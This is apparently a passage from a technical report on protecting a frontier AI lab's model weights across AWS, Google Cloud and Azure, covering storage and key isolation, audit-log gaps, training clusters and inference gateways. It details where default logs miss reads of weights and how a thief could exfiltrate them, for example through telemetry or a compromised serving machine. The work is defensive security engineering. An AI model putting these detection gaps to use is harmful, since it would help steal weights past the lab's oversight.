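The lab knows that its weights are its most sensitive data, and only a few systems need to read them. It can keep the provider's resource hierarchy for everything else and add one branch for weights, much as Microsoft's newer sovereignty guidance gives each data classification its own management group.

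Sorting by sensitivity has a weakness, because sensitivity changes over time and people have reasons to understate it. A researcher who wants to work quickly may call a checkpoint experimental. The lab can avoid relying on anyone's label by configuring training jobs to write checkpoints only to the weights branch and requiring a second person to approve moving a model out.

### Where the weights land by default

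AWS provides no dedicated account for model weights, so the simplest setup is for the cluster to save checkpoints to an S3 bucket in its own account. That account's administrators, any role in it with permission to read S3, and the central roles described earlier could then read the checkpoints. By default, S3 encrypts new files with keys that AWS manages, so readers need no separate permission to decrypt them.

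If the lab chooses a customer-managed key, AWS's *Security OU* recommends keeping the key in the account that uses it. Managing all keys centrally can run into request limits and overload the security team with routine work, while local keys confine a mistake to one account. With local keys, however, someone who takes over the account that stores the weights gets both the bucket and its key.

On Google Cloud, the checkpoints would go into a bucket in one of the development folder's workload projects. Google Cloud suggests using Cloud Storage as a central repository for model files and sharing them by granting teammates access to particular buckets. This is convenient for most companies, but each grant adds someone who can read the weights. Google holds the encryption keys unless the lab asks for its own. Those would go in the development folder's key project, apart from the data, which is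 the best default key placement of the three clouds. Google Cloud's *Best practices for using CMEKs* (customer-managed encryption keys) also advises having different people manage the keys and use them.

On Azure, the weights would go in a storage account in the team's subscription. Microsoft's *Encryption and key management in Azure* recommends Microsoft-managed keys unless a company has a reason not to use them, and advises against a central vault for application keys. Microsoft recommends a separate vault for each application, environment and region. Most teams would create that vault beside the storage account, under the same administrators.

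### Whether anyone would see a read

If someone downloaded one file of the weights, the default logs on all three clouds would probably not show it.

CloudTrail classes reading an S3 file as a "data event", and according to AWS's *Logging data events*, trails leave those out unless a customer adds them and pays extra. When AWS (2022) introduced the organization-wide trail, it explained that Control Tower sets no logging options beyond a check that logging is on. So although AWS writes that Control Tower logs all actions, the default trail would record changes to the bucket's policy but not the copying of the weights. A lab that uses the Landing Zone Accelerator should check its configuration files, which can set up a trail with other options.

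AWS also recommends running GuardDuty, its threat detection service, in every account. One feature, on by default for new users, monitors S3 reads through a separate stream of records, so GuardDuty may raise an alert about a theft that the lab's own logs did not record. It only raises alerts about suspicious activity, though, so the lab would still have no list of everyone who read the file last month.

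Google Cloud records reads in its Data Access logs, which the blueprint leaves off. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* describes gaps that remain after a customer turns them on. The logs don't track access to public files, so if someone made the bucket public, later downloads would leave no audit entry. They also omit a signed-in user's email and IP address when that user downloads a file through a browser outside the Google Cloud console.

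In Azure's landing zone, the logging initiative that Microsoft attaches to the intermediate root does not cover storage accounts or the blob service that holds their files. This gap is easy to miss because Microsoft lists more than 130 resource types that the initiative does support, including key vaults and firewalls. According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*, Azure neither collects nor stores blob storage logs until someone creates a diagnostic setting, which tells Azure where to send them.

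To log reads of weights held in Azure Blob Storage, a lab needs Microsoft's ready-made policy for Blob Services, or its own diagnostic setting that includes the StorageRead category. *Configure Diagnostic Settings for Storage Accounts to Sentinel at Scale*, a practitioner's guide, reports that the similarly named policy "Configure diagnostic settings for Storage Accounts to Log Analytics workspace" collects only usage metrics. Older deployments may behave differently, because Azure landing zones used custom logging policies until May 2024, according to Microsoft's *Known Issues*.

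| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely home for checkpoints | Bucket in the training account | Bucket in a development project | Storage account in a Corp subscription |
| Default encryption key | AWS manages it | Google manages it | Microsoft manages it |
| Recommended home for a customer-managed key | Same account as the data | Key project in the same stage folder | A vault for that application alone |
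| Log of a new grant on the storage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of one file being read | No | No | No |
| What the lab has to turn on | S3 data events for the weights buckets | Data Access logs (DATA_READ) for Cloud Storage | Diagnostic setting with StorageRead on the blob service |

### How large the log would be

The providers leave these logs off because of their volume and cost, so the lab should estimate both. Programs usually download a large file in pieces, and each request adds a log entry. If the lab's machines read V bytes a day in requests of c bytes each, the log gains V/c entries a day.

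If each of the 100 serving copies restarts once a day and loads 2 TB, and the training run resumes from a 12 TB checkpoint three times a day, they read 200 TB and 36 TB a day respectively. With 64 MB requests, that 236 TB generates about 3.7 million log entries a day. At 2 KB per entry, the logs take up 7.4 GB a day, or 2.7 TB a year. Logging the hourly checkpoint writes as well would add 4.5 million entries a day.

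Even at an assumed price of $3 per gigabyte, the log of reads would cost about $22 a day. Requests of 8 MB would produce eight times as many entries and cost about $177 a day. Both amounts are trivial compared with the cost of the cluster. The surprise bills came from logging every service in a company, whereas the lab needs these logs for only a couple of buckets. AWS's event selectors can limit logging to named buckets, but a selector that covers two buckets won't log activity in a third that someone creates later.

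The harder problem is noticing a theft among the legitimate reads. Copying the 2 TB model takes 31,250 requests of 64 MB, less than 1% of the day's total, so an alarm based on volume would probably miss it. Comparing the log with the job schedule would work better, since each restart of a serving copy should account for one 2 TB load. Google Cloud lets a program attach information, such as a job number, to each request, and records it in the log. A thief could attach a false number, so the lab has to check that the job started.

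### One unit for the files and another for the keys

The changed design gives the weights an isolation unit that holds only storage, with one store for checkpoints and one for released models. The unit has no virtual machines, notebooks or functions. Nobody signs in to it for daily work, and staff change it through a dedicated pipeline that requires a second person's approval.

The ban on computing keeps machines out of the storage unit, so nobody can log in to one there and act under its identity. Google Cloud warns that this includes fetching the access token the machine uses to make requests.

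On AWS, the lab can enforce the ban by replacing the account's allow-everything policy with one that allows only S3 and the logging actions the account needs. According to *AWS Landing Zone, Part 2* (Lavhate, 2026), allow statements in these policies have been able to name individual resources since September 2025. The lab could use this to limit the account to its two buckets, which would also avoid the trap with the third bucket. Google Cloud and Azure have policies that restrict which services or resource types a project or subscription may use.

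The keys go in a second unit, with different administrators, under a different grouping node. On AWS, that node can't be the Security organizational unit, because Control Tower restricts adding accounts there. Storage administrators can't use the keys, and key administrators can't read the files. AWS describes key administrators who manage a key's life cycle but can't encrypt or decrypt with it.

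This arrangement departs from AWS's advice to keep keys with the data. However, AWS's objections to central keys depend on having many keys and many requests, and the lab has two keys and a few readers. The arrangement fits Google Cloud's practice if the lab treats weights as a separate stage, and Microsoft's if each vault is used only for the weights.

Keeping the encryption key in a separate account adds more protection on AWS than on Google Cloud or Azure. On AWS, a caller who reads a file encrypted with a customer-managed key also needs permission to use the key, so a separate key account adds a second check on every reader. On Google Cloud, according to its key guidance, the storage service's own agent holds the permission to use the key, and a user needs only permission on the files. Azure works in a similar way. On either of these two, a thief with a valid read credential would receive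 decrypted weights without needing permission to use the key. The key's administrators could still stop all reading at once by disabling it.

To make the key check each reader on those clouds, the lab can encrypt the weights before storing them:

1. The training job generates a random data key and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
2. It asks the key service to encrypt, or "wrap", the data key under a master key that never leaves the service.
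3. It stores the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped data key together, then discards the plain data key.
4. A reader downloads both and asks the key service, under its own identity, to unwrap the data key.

Decryption adds little work for the machines that read the weights. If one processor core decrypts 1 GB a second, 50 cores decrypt the 2 TB model in 40 seconds. The key log also becomes much easier to monitor than the storage log. If 512 training machines each request the key on three resumes a day, and 200 serving machines each request it once a day, the key log gets about 1,700 entries a day, compared with 3.7 million in the storage log.

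Separate key administrators can cut the lab off from its own weights. Google Cloud waits 30 days by default before destroying a key, but the key's creator can shorten that to 24 hours. The key stops working as soon as the waiting period begins. The lab should enforce a 30-day minimum by policy and set an alert on every request to disable or destroy a key. It also needs a working key for each region where it serves the model, because some stored resources can't use a key from another region.

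### The access rule

The design has two identities that may read weights. The first, training-job, reads checkpoints from the training network, and the second, model-server, reads released models from the serving network. In pseudocode:

```
READERS:
  training-job : store = checkpoints, network = training
  model-server : store = releases,    network = serving

to read a file, or to unwrap its data key:
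  if caller is not in READERS                     -> refuse
  if file is not in the caller's store            -> refuse
  if request is not from the caller's network     -> refuse
  otherwise                                       -> allow

log every request, allowed or refused
```

The storage unit and the key unit each apply the rule, so a mistake in one doesn't stop the other from enforcing the rule. Keeping checkpoints and releases in separate stores protects the unreleased model from the machines that handle outside users' requests. When a model is ready, a training job approved by a second person converts the last checkpoint and writes the result to the releases store. The job's identity can add files there but not replace or delete them.

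**AWS** can express the rule for checkpoints as two statements in a resource control policy on the weights branch:

```
{ "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject*",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/*",
  "Condition": { "ArnNotEquals": {
    "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/training-job" } } },

{ "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject*",
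  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/*",
  "Condition": { "StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0training" } } }
```

The two conditions need separate statements because AWS applies a "deny" only when all the conditions in a statement match. A single statement would refuse only callers with both the wrong identity and the wrong network. The asterisk after GetObject extends the rule to older versions of a file, which take a different permission to read. A bucket policy could contain the same text, but the storage account's own administrators could then rewrite it. A similar pair of statements covers the keys.

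**Google Cloud** splits the rule between permissions and a service perimeter around the storage and key projects. The perimeter has one ingress rule per identity, which specifies the project whose network that identity calls from. Ingress rules specify projects, not individual buckets, so each bucket's permissions have to deny model-server access to the checkpoints. The blueprint starts the perimeter in dry-run mode, so the lab also has to switch it to enforced mode.

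**Azure** has no close equivalent to a perimeter that lists identities, so the lab builds the rule from several settings. It uses two storage accounts, each with public access turned off and a private connection from only one network. It gives each identity a role that can read one account's files, and a role on one vault that can unwrap that account's encryption keys. The lab must also disable the account keys, a pair of passwords that come with every storage account. Anyone with either password can read everything in the account without being on any list of readers, and Azure's Owner role includes permission to look them up.

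AWS's IAM Access Analyzer has a paid feature that lists everyone inside the organization who can reach chosen resources. AWS advises using it sparingly, for sensitive resources that need restricted access even within the organization. The weights buckets and their keys clearly qualify.

### A legitimate read and a stolen credential

A serving machine restarts and needs the released model.

1. The machine requests the files as model-server. The storage unit finds that identity on the list, the files in the releases store and the request coming from the serving network, and sends the encrypted files.
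2. The machine asks the key unit to unwrap the data key. The same three checks pass.
3. The machine decrypts the weights into its accelerators' memory.
4. The storage log gains about 31,250 entries and the key log one for each machine that loads the model. Both match a restart in the job schedule.

A thief could exploit a flaw in the software that handles customers' requests, steal model-server's access token and use it on a server rented from another company. With the default settings, the token is enough to copy the whole model, and no default log records the reads.

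With the changed design:

1. The storage unit finds model-server on the list and the file in the right store.
2. The request comes from an unknown network, so the storage unit refuses it.
3. If the thief had already obtained the encrypted files some other way, the key unit would refuse to unwrap the data key for the same reason.
4. The lab gets a log entry showing model-server calling from outside the serving network. That should almost never happen in normal operation, so the lab can alert someone immediately. On Google Cloud the refusal goes into the Policy Denied logs, which customers cannot disable.

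A researcher's stolen password would fail at the first check, because no person is on the list.

### What still gets through

The thief does better by staying on the compromised serving machine, because requests from there come from the right identity on the right network and the rule allows them. The thief can then read every model in the releases store, but not the successor in the checkpoints store. The lab can limit the loss by removing from that releases store any models it no longer serves.

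A compromised training identity is a serious risk because it can read the newest checkpoint and the researchers' own code runs under it. The lab can give each training run its own identity and store, so that a compromise exposes one model rather than the whole archive. Checkpoint reads that don't match a training run resuming should trigger an alert. But a program that copies the checkpoint while legitimately loading it creates no extra entry in the storage or key logs, so the lab would have to detect the weights leaving the cluster.

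The rule also covers only the storage unit, not checkpoints on a training machine's own disk or in backups of that disk. AWS also counts direct reads of disk snapshots as data events, so the default trail doesn't record them. Lavhate lists Cognito, CloudWatch Logs and DynamoDB as the services recently added to resource control policies, so these policies probably still don't cover disks.

Security tools can also gain read access to weights. AWS's Macie scans S3 files for sensitive data such as personal records, and AWS explains how to let it read files encrypted with a customer-managed key. Macie has nothing useful to look for in model weights, so the lab should leave it off the key's list of users.

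Finally, administrators above the storage unit can change the rule, so the lab needs to know quickly when someone does. Google Cloud's blueprint includes sample code that reports permission changes in real time, but it covers only grants of powerful roles such as Organization Administrator, Owner and Editor, so a grant of read access to the weights bucket would not trigger it. The blueprint's other sample searches the logs for suspicious events every 15 minutes. In that time, a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy 1.1 TB, more than half the model. The lab should extend the real-time version to cover any new grant on the weights buckets and keys, and any edit of the perimeter.

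## Training: fitting a large cluster into the default layout

Landing zones keep teams apart by giving each its own isolation unit, but a lab can't split a single training run across those units. The run's accelerators have to share one fast network, which on AWS and Google Cloud can't extend beyond one zone (a data center or a few neighboring ones). The lab can still put supporting resources in separate units, such as the machine reservation and the data that jobs read.

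The providers' architecture guides offer little help. AWS omits best practices for model training from its checklist for generative AI systems, although an update added advice on HyperPod, its service for running large training clusters. Microsoft puts a training cluster in an ordinary application landing zone.

Suppose the hypothetical lab has 512 training machines with eight accelerators each and pays $3 an hour for each of the 4,096 accelerators. The cluster costs about $295,000 a day whether or not anyone uses it, so a layout that leaves part of it idle is expensive.

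### Which reserved machines can be shared

Accelerators are scarce, so customers usually reserve them in advance. AWS calls its short-term reservations Capacity Blocks. In one AWS example, a data science team reserves GPUs for two weeks and finishes in four days, while a computer vision team waits another week to start. Since February 2026, the first team's account has been able to share its block with the second team's account, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026).

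Sharing a reservation gives accounts much less access to each other than sharing a cluster does. According to AWS's *Share Capacity Blocks*, the owner can't modify machines that other accounts start, and those accounts can see only the block's total and free capacity. The accounts share the right to start machines, but their data stays separate.

On AWS, accounts can share a Capacity Block only within one organization, and they can't share blocks of UltraServers, which link as many as 72 GPUs very tightly. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* lists a limit of 256 reserved machines per organization on any date, half of what the lab needs. The alternative is an on-demand reservation, which has no fixed end date. Since August 2025, accounts have been able to share these reservations even when the machines are in a cluster placement group, which keeps them physically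 close together (AWS, *New Sharing and Targeting Capabilities for EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, 2025).

HyperPod customers can reserve machines through training plans instead, but these plans can't be shared. According to AWS's *Reserve Flexible Training Plans for ML workloads*, a plan covers at most 64 machines, so the lab would need at least eight plans. A plan bought for HyperPod can't be switched to serving models, and AWS doesn't allow cancellations.

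Two accounts that share a reservation still can't train one model together over separate networks. AWS's accelerators communicate over EFA, and AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* explains that EFA traffic can't cross from one private network to another. AWS's *Shared placement groups* suggests peering the accounts' networks, but a peering link carries only ordinary traffic. Because the restriction is on crossing networks, accounts with machines in one common network might be able to train together, but they would lose the network separation that is a large part of the reason for having two accounts.

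On Google Cloud, a reservation belongs to one project by default. Google Cloud's *About reservations* says that a project can share a reservation with up to 100 others in the same organization, once an administrator adds the owning project to a list in an organization policy. However, a shared reservation can't include a compact placement policy, which is a request to place machines close together. Ordinary reservations also exclude A3 Ultra, A4 and A4X machines, the virtual machines that use Google Cloud's fastest GPU networks. For those, the lab must arrange capacity another way and ask Google whether several projects can use it. Sharing is simpler for TPUs, Google's own accelerators. Google Cloud's *Share a Cloud TPU reservation* explains how to share an existing reservation with up to 100 projects.

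Azure's large GPU machines exchange data over InfiniBand, a fast type of network. They generally have to belong to one scale set, a group of machines managed together in a single subscription. Microsoft recommends starting with a ready-made cluster that runs Slurm, a scheduler that queues jobs and assigns them to machines, but doesn't explain in that guidance how several subscriptions could share the reserved hardware.

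| Reserved capacity | Can several isolation units use it? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Block | Yes, in one organization | No UltraServers; 256 machines per organization |
| AWS on-demand reservation | Yes | Accelerator traffic stays in one network |
| AWS training plan | No | 64 machines per plan |
| Google Cloud GPU reservation | Yes, up to 100 projects | No compact placement if shared; excludes most of the newest machines |
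| Google Cloud TPU reservation | Yes, up to 100 projects | One organization; needs a policy change |
| Azure InfiniBand cluster | Generally one subscription | Microsoft's cluster guidance doesn't cover sharing |

Because of these limits, a lab that moved its main training run into a separate organization to keep it away from company-wide administrators couldn't lend idle machines back to its researchers through Capacity Blocks or Google Cloud's shared reservations.

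The clouds count quotas per isolation unit, which adds paperwork. AWS's *Prerequisites for using SageMaker HyperPod* lists account-level limits on the number of machines in one cluster and across all clusters. Google Cloud counts a shared reservation twice, once against the owner's quota when the owner creates it and again against the quota of whichever project uses the machines. The lab would therefore need quota for 1,024 machines to run 512. Google Cloud's *Best practices for shared reservations* recommends an owner project that creates the reservation but doesn't use it. That suits a lab because the project that controls who gets machines then contains no model weights.

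### Keeping the file system close

Training jobs usually write checkpoints to a parallel file system, which spreads each file over many servers so that thousands of processes can write at once. Lustre is a common one, and all three clouds offer a managed version.

AWS's *Mounting Amazon FSx file systems from on-premises or a peered Amazon VPC* says machines in one account can use a Lustre file system in another over a peering link. But for EFA, the faster route, AWS requires the machines to be in the same zone and block of network addresses as the file system. AWS also tells HyperPod customers to keep the file system in the cluster's own network. Google Cloud's *Configure a VPC network* shows that managed Lustre connects by peering. The fast GPU networks don't allow peering, so checkpoints have to travel over each machine's ordinary network connection.

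In practice, the file system belongs in the same isolation unit as the cluster. The access rule for the weight storage unit therefore doesn't protect the newest checkpoint, which reaches Lustre first, where anyone with access to the file system can read it. The lab should copy each checkpoint to the weight storage unit as soon as it is written, and keep only the last two or three on Lustre for restarts.

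If training pauses to write a 12 TB checkpoint, a five-minute write every hour wastes 8% of the cluster's time. Sending the same checkpoint through a firewall that handles 100 gigabits a second would take 16 minutes and waste more than a quarter of it. Checkpoints should therefore go to storage over a private connection that bypasses the hub, and the lab has to rely on the storage unit's own rules and a service perimeter to protect them.

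### Why accelerator traffic can't go through the hub

Accelerator traffic can't pass through a hub's firewall. EFA bypasses the operating system's usual network software, and AWS describes EFA traffic as not routable. Google Cloud's fast GPU networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory directly. According to Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles*, these networks block peering, static routes and connections to a hub. They also block Packet Mirroring, so the lab can't use it to send a copy of the traffic to an inspection tool.

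A firewall couldn't handle the traffic between machines in a large training cluster. If each machine can send 3.2 terabits a second to the others, 512 machines can together send more than 1,600 terabits a second. To inspect it all, the lab would need over 16,000 firewalls that each handle 100 gigabits a second.

Losing this inspection is less serious than it sounds, because accelerator connections on Google Cloud can't have external addresses and EFA traffic on AWS can't leave its own network. A thief would have to send the weights out through a machine's ordinary connection, which the lab can still inspect.

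The larger risk is inside the accelerator network. Google Cloud's fast GPU networks reverse the landing zone's usual rule and allow all traffic between machines by default. Firewall rules that the security team sets on folders or the whole organization don't apply to these networks. An intruder on one machine could reach every other machine on the same fast network, and Google Cloud doesn't log connections allowed only by the default rules.

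On virtual machines, the lab can close this gap with a separate firewall policy:

1. Write a rule that refuses all incoming traffic on the GPU network.
2. Label the machines in each group with a secure tag.
3. Add a higher-priority rule that lets machines with the same tag communicate.

The firewall filters each packet separately and doesn't track connections, so the rules have to allow traffic in both directions. Bare-metal machines, which customers rent without the provider's virtualization layer, don't support these policies, so a lab that wants to keep two groups apart there has to put them on separate networks.

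On AWS, the lab can reduce the attack surface further because some network cards can run in EFA-only mode, without an IP address. If every card except the main one uses that mode, the lab has only one connection per machine to watch.

### The traffic that should pass through it

Most of what a training machine sends over its ordinary network connection is small enough to inspect. The main exceptions are checkpoints and training data.

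| Traffic | Route |
|---|---|
| Partial results between accelerators | Accelerator network, which no firewall inspects |
| Checkpoints and training data | Private connection to storage |
| Software packages | Internal mirror, which fetches them through the hub |
| Researcher logins | Hub, or a login gateway |
| Telemetry | Log store inside the landing zone |

The cluster needs a mirror, an internal copy of the public software package sources. If all 512 machines download a 20-gigabyte container directly, they pull 10 TB through the firewall, which takes more than two hours at 10 gigabits a second. With a mirror, the container crosses the firewall once, in 16 seconds. Only the mirror needs to contact public package sites, so the machines holding the weights need no internet access. Google Cloud recommends its Secure Web Proxy for customers who want to limit outbound traffic to trusted web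 services, and the lab could route the mirror's outbound traffic through it.

Google Cloud's blueprint already allows login connections from Identity-Aware Proxy, a gateway that checks a user's identity before passing on the connection. The lab should make this the only way to log in, and should record the sessions.

Telemetry is the data that machines send about temperature, errors and training progress. At a fairly modest 50 kilobytes a second per machine, the cluster sends 2.2 TB a day, slightly more than the size of the whole model. Many companies send this data to an outside monitoring service. If the lab did so, a thief could hide the model's weights in the traffic, because everyone expects it to be large. Telemetry should therefore stay inside the landing zone.

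### Defaults that get in the way

Several standard landing-zone settings would stop a cluster from starting, or stop it halfway through a run.

**Region limits.** Companies often restrict which regions teams may use, but the largest clusters are available only in some locations. SageMaker, the AWS service that includes HyperPod, offers UltraServers only in a Dallas zone attached to the US East region, and Google Cloud offers RDMA networks in a limited set of zones. The lab should allow the extra region only for the grouping node that holds the cluster. Allowing it company-wide would let people copy the weights to one more region.

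**Cost controls.** Microsoft's *Governance recommendations for AI workloads on Azure infrastructure (IaaS)* advises customers to require tags on resources and schedule machines to shut down outside working hours. A scheduled shutdown would stop a training run every evening. Required tags can also keep the scheduler from replacing a failed machine, because Azure can refuse the new one if the scheduler doesn't apply the right tags.

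Microsoft also recommends installing its monitoring agent on all virtual machines by default. Engineers will want to test first whether the agent slows training runs. The security team should ask who controls it, because it runs on the machines that hold the newest model weights.

Security teams often forbid network peering because it joins networks that are supposed to be separate. On Google Cloud, that ban would block managed Lustre. The GPU networks for Google Cloud's bare-metal machines use only IPv6, so a policy that disables IPv6 everywhere would probably stop clusters of those machines from starting.

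In Google Cloud's blueprint, the Shared VPC host project, which owns the network, and the project that runs the machines usually sit in different folders. Google Cloud requires the administrator who connects them to have Shared VPC Admin rights over both folders. A lab that puts its cluster in a restricted folder would therefore have to grant those rights over the folder to a company-wide network administrator. It could avoid this by putting the cluster in a "floating" project with its own network, but it would have to recreate the firewall rules there.

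If the lab shares a Capacity Block with its training unit, a new training account that Control Tower has put in Sandbox can't use the block until someone moves the account. Sharing the block with the whole organization avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because every sandbox account can then start machines in it. Capacity Blocks are first-come, first-served, even for the owner, so a sandbox experiment could take machines that the main run needs. Stopping the sharing wouldn't free those machines immediately, because machines that are already running can continue until 30 minutes before the block expires.

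### Retraining a model for every stage

Under Google Cloud's generative AI and machine learning blueprint, a company retrains its model at each stage so that it can trace the model to reviewed code and data. Repeating a large pretraining run this way is prohibitively expensive. A nine-week run on 384 machines uses 4.6 million accelerator-hours and costs $13.9 million. Repeating it in non-production and production would cost another $27.9 million and delay the release by 18 weeks.

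Retraining would also give the public a different model from the one the evaluation team tested. Rounding depends on the order in which accelerators add numbers, and over a long run the small differences lead to different weights. Engineers also change the code during a run, for example to fix a fault or restart from an earlier checkpoint, so no single version of the code produced the final weights.

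The lab can get most of the benefit by other means. It can rehearse the code at each stage with a small model on eight machines for a day, at about $4,600 per stage. During the real run, it can keep a signed record for each checkpoint, listing the code version and fingerprints of the data, that checkpoint and the one before it. Anyone can then trace the released model back through every change. The lab promotes the model by copying the files and checking that the fingerprint still matches.

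Google Cloud's method still makes sense for small fine-tuning jobs, since twelve hours on eight machines costs only about $2,300.

### What labs have published

Frontier labs have said little about how they arrange their clusters. The best-known account, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, dates from June 2024 and may be out of date. OpenAI said it built its research infrastructure on Azure and managed the work with Kubernetes, using Kubernetes roles to limit what each person could do. It blocked outbound network traffic except to approved destinations and ran some riskier tasks in containers with extra isolation. This resembles the first of the two designs below, in which many people share a cluster and software keeps them apart.

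Anthropic described a different kind of control in May 2025, when it activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. It had begun to limit the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, a rate limit makes them slow to copy. At 100 megabits a second, copying the hypothetical lab's 2 TB model takes 44 hours, which gives the security team time to notice. This control suits a training cluster well because very little legitimate traffic needs to leave once checkpoints and telemetry stay inside.

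Cloud providers publish more detail, but about test clusters rather than any lab's own. Vanzo, Chia and colleagues (2025) describe a template for a Slurm cluster with managed Lustre storage in *Announcing the AI Infrastructure on Azure repository*. In Microsoft's tests, training speed grew almost in proportion to cluster size from 8 GPUs to 1,024, which is a quarter of the hypothetical lab's cluster. They also report that one Azure storage account has delivered 25 terabits a second. At that speed, a 2 TB model leaves storage in less than a second, so any limit on how fast a thief could copy it has to come from the network.

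### One shared cluster

The lab could put all 512 machines in one isolation unit and let the scheduler separate the teams. *Multi-account support for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance*, a walkthrough by AWS staff republished by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, puts the cluster in account A, the researchers in account B and the training data in account C.

1. A researcher signs in to account B and takes on a role in account A.
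2. The role lets the researcher submit jobs only in the team's namespace, which is a partition inside the Kubernetes cluster.
3. The scheduler checks the team's allowance and starts the job on free machines.
4. The job runs under an identity of its own, which can read only the data that the team may use in account C.

Since March 2026, teams have also been able to borrow unallocated cluster capacity beyond their guaranteed allowance, up to a limit that the administrator sets, according to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod now supports idle resource sharing for dynamic cluster utilization* (2026).

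This design uses the hardware well and keeps researchers' own accounts away from the cluster's. But teams now share machines and are separated only by software. Anyone who administers the cluster can cross that boundary, and so can anyone who finds a flaw that lets a program escape from its container. Even without a flaw, researchers' edit rights in their namespace normally let them run commands inside a live job, which is how the AWS staff test data access. A researcher who does this in the main run's namespace can read whatever the job can read, including the newest checkpoint.

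This is an acceptable risk for teams that work on small models or public data, but it makes the security of the next frontier model's weights depend on the configuration of a system that every researcher uses all day.

### Separate units by sensitivity

The other design gives each sensitivity class its own isolation unit, with its own cluster, network and file system. Work that reads the newest weights runs in a frontier unit, and all other work runs in a research unit. The drawback is stranded capacity, where machines sit idle in one unit while people in another wait.

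If unit i has cᵢ machines and its users want dᵢ, the number of stranded machines is:

Σ max(0, cᵢ − dᵢ) − max(0, Σ cᵢ − Σ dᵢ)

The first term counts the idle machines when the units are separate, and the second counts those that would be idle even in a single pool.

Suppose the frontier unit has 384 machines and the research unit has 128. In a 12-week quarter, the main run uses all of the frontier unit's machines for nine weeks. For the other three weeks, the frontier team prepares its next run and needs only 96 machines, while the researchers have enough jobs queued to fill 400.

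| During the three weeks | Separate units | One pool |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | 224 | 496 |
| Machines idle | 288 | 16 |
| Research machines wanted but unavailable | 272 | 0 |

The separation leaves 272 machines idle. Over three weeks, that comes to 1.1 million accelerator-hours, or about 13% of the cluster's capacity for the quarter, at a cost of $3.3 million.

Splitting the machines more finely leaves more of them idle. If the lab split the 128 research machines equally among four teams that wanted 8, 16, 50 and 54 machines, 40 would sit idle even though the teams together wanted all 128.

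The lab can recover most of the loss without merging the two units. It keeps the reservation in a third unit that runs no jobs, and moves whole machines between the frontier and research units when a run starts or ends. The frontier account shuts down 272 machines, and the research account starts fresh ones in the same reserved capacity. No machine belongs to both units at once, and no disk or file system passes between them. If each move takes a day, the two moves cost $313,000 in idle time, so the lab recovers about 90% of the $3.3 million.

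This seems the better design for a frontier lab. The scheduler still separates teams inside the research unit, but a failure of that separation would expose much less there. Researchers whose experiments need the newest weights must work in the frontier unit under its stricter rules, and some will find this slow. The lab should expect requests to let a single checkpoint into the research cluster, and should refuse them.

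How easily the machines move depends on the cloud. AWS fits best because accounts can share on-demand reservations, although the lab would have to check that sharing covers its type of machine. Google Cloud's shared TPU reservations work similarly, but the newest GPUs need a separate arrangement. On Azure, the lab would shrink the cluster in one subscription and enlarge the cluster in the other. Unless Microsoft agrees to hold the machines during the move, another customer could take them.

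The lab also needs a way to get the machines back. The owner of a Capacity Block can't shut down machines that another account has started, and Google Cloud doesn't let an owner remove a project from a shared TPU reservation while that project is using it. The research unit should therefore limit how long jobs run, and someone there should have the authority to stop them before the next frontier run begins. To allow for the moves, the frontier unit needs quota for 384 machines and the research unit for 400. On Google Cloud, the owner project needs quota for another 512.

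## Inference: serving weights from accounts that face users

Of the hypothetical lab's three workloads, inference fits the default layouts best, because the lab's API is a public web service and cloud providers have spent two decades designing layouts for such services.

AWS's layout gives the application a production account, with a web firewall at the entrance and the servers in private subnets. AWS also recommends capping how many requests a caller can send, since every call to a model costs money. On Google Cloud, *Mastering secure AI on Google Cloud, a practical guide for enterprises* (Larbi and Peterside, 2025) places a load balancer and a web firewall called Cloud Armor in front, and connects applications to models over private endpoints. *AI Azure Landing Zone* (Mohapatra, 2025) puts the public entrance in the connectivity subscription, the applications in a second subscription and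 the models in a third.

The lab can test new serving software with a small model in development and non-production before releasing it to production. The real weights should go straight to production, because each earlier stage would add a copy in a less secure unit. When a new model is ready, the lab can start one copy in production and let only the evaluation team query it until someone approves the launch.

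These layouts assume that the model belongs to someone else and runs behind the provider's service. An attacker who breaks into the application might get customer records but could not reach the weights. The hypothetical lab runs its own model, with 20 copies in each of five regions, and the simplest deployment would put the public web server on the same machines. The serving software must unpack whatever customers send, including images and documents, and a flaw in that code would let an attacker run programs on the machines that hold the weights.

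### Splitting the gateway from the accelerators

The lab can avoid this by dividing the service between two isolation units:

1. The gateway unit has the only public addresses. Its machines check the customer's credentials, enforce quotas, unpack uploaded files and turn text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model reads and writes. The gateway's identity has no permission on the weights or their keys.
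2. The accelerator unit holds the machines that run the model, and its network has no route to or from the internet. It publishes one private endpoint, which accepts tokens from the gateway and returns tokens.
3. A relay, meaning a few small machines inside the accelerator unit, passes everything between that endpoint and the accelerators. It limits how much data can leave.
4. The accelerators fetch the weights from the releases store as model-server, one of the two identities on the storage unit's list of readers. That identity can read released models and can't write to any storage.
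5. Nobody logs in to the accelerator machines. If one misbehaves, automation replaces it. This is much easier than on a training cluster, because the serving software is finished.

An attacker who gets in through a malformed image now reaches the gateway unit. That is still serious, because customers' requests pass through it. But to reach the weights, the attacker needs a second flaw, this one in software that accepts little more than lists of numbers.

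The ban on writing to storage matters as much as the missing internet route. A private connection to cloud storage is so fast that a compromised machine with write access to a bucket could get 2 TB out without touching the relay. On AWS, a private storage endpoint allows requests to any bucket by default, including one in the attacker's account, so the lab has to attach a policy that allows only reads from the releases bucket. On Google Cloud, an enforced service perimeter provides this protection. An Azure private endpoint leads to a single storage account, which has to refuse writes from the serving machines. Data can also leak more slowly through name lookups, so the accelerator unit should be able to look up only a short list of internal addresses.

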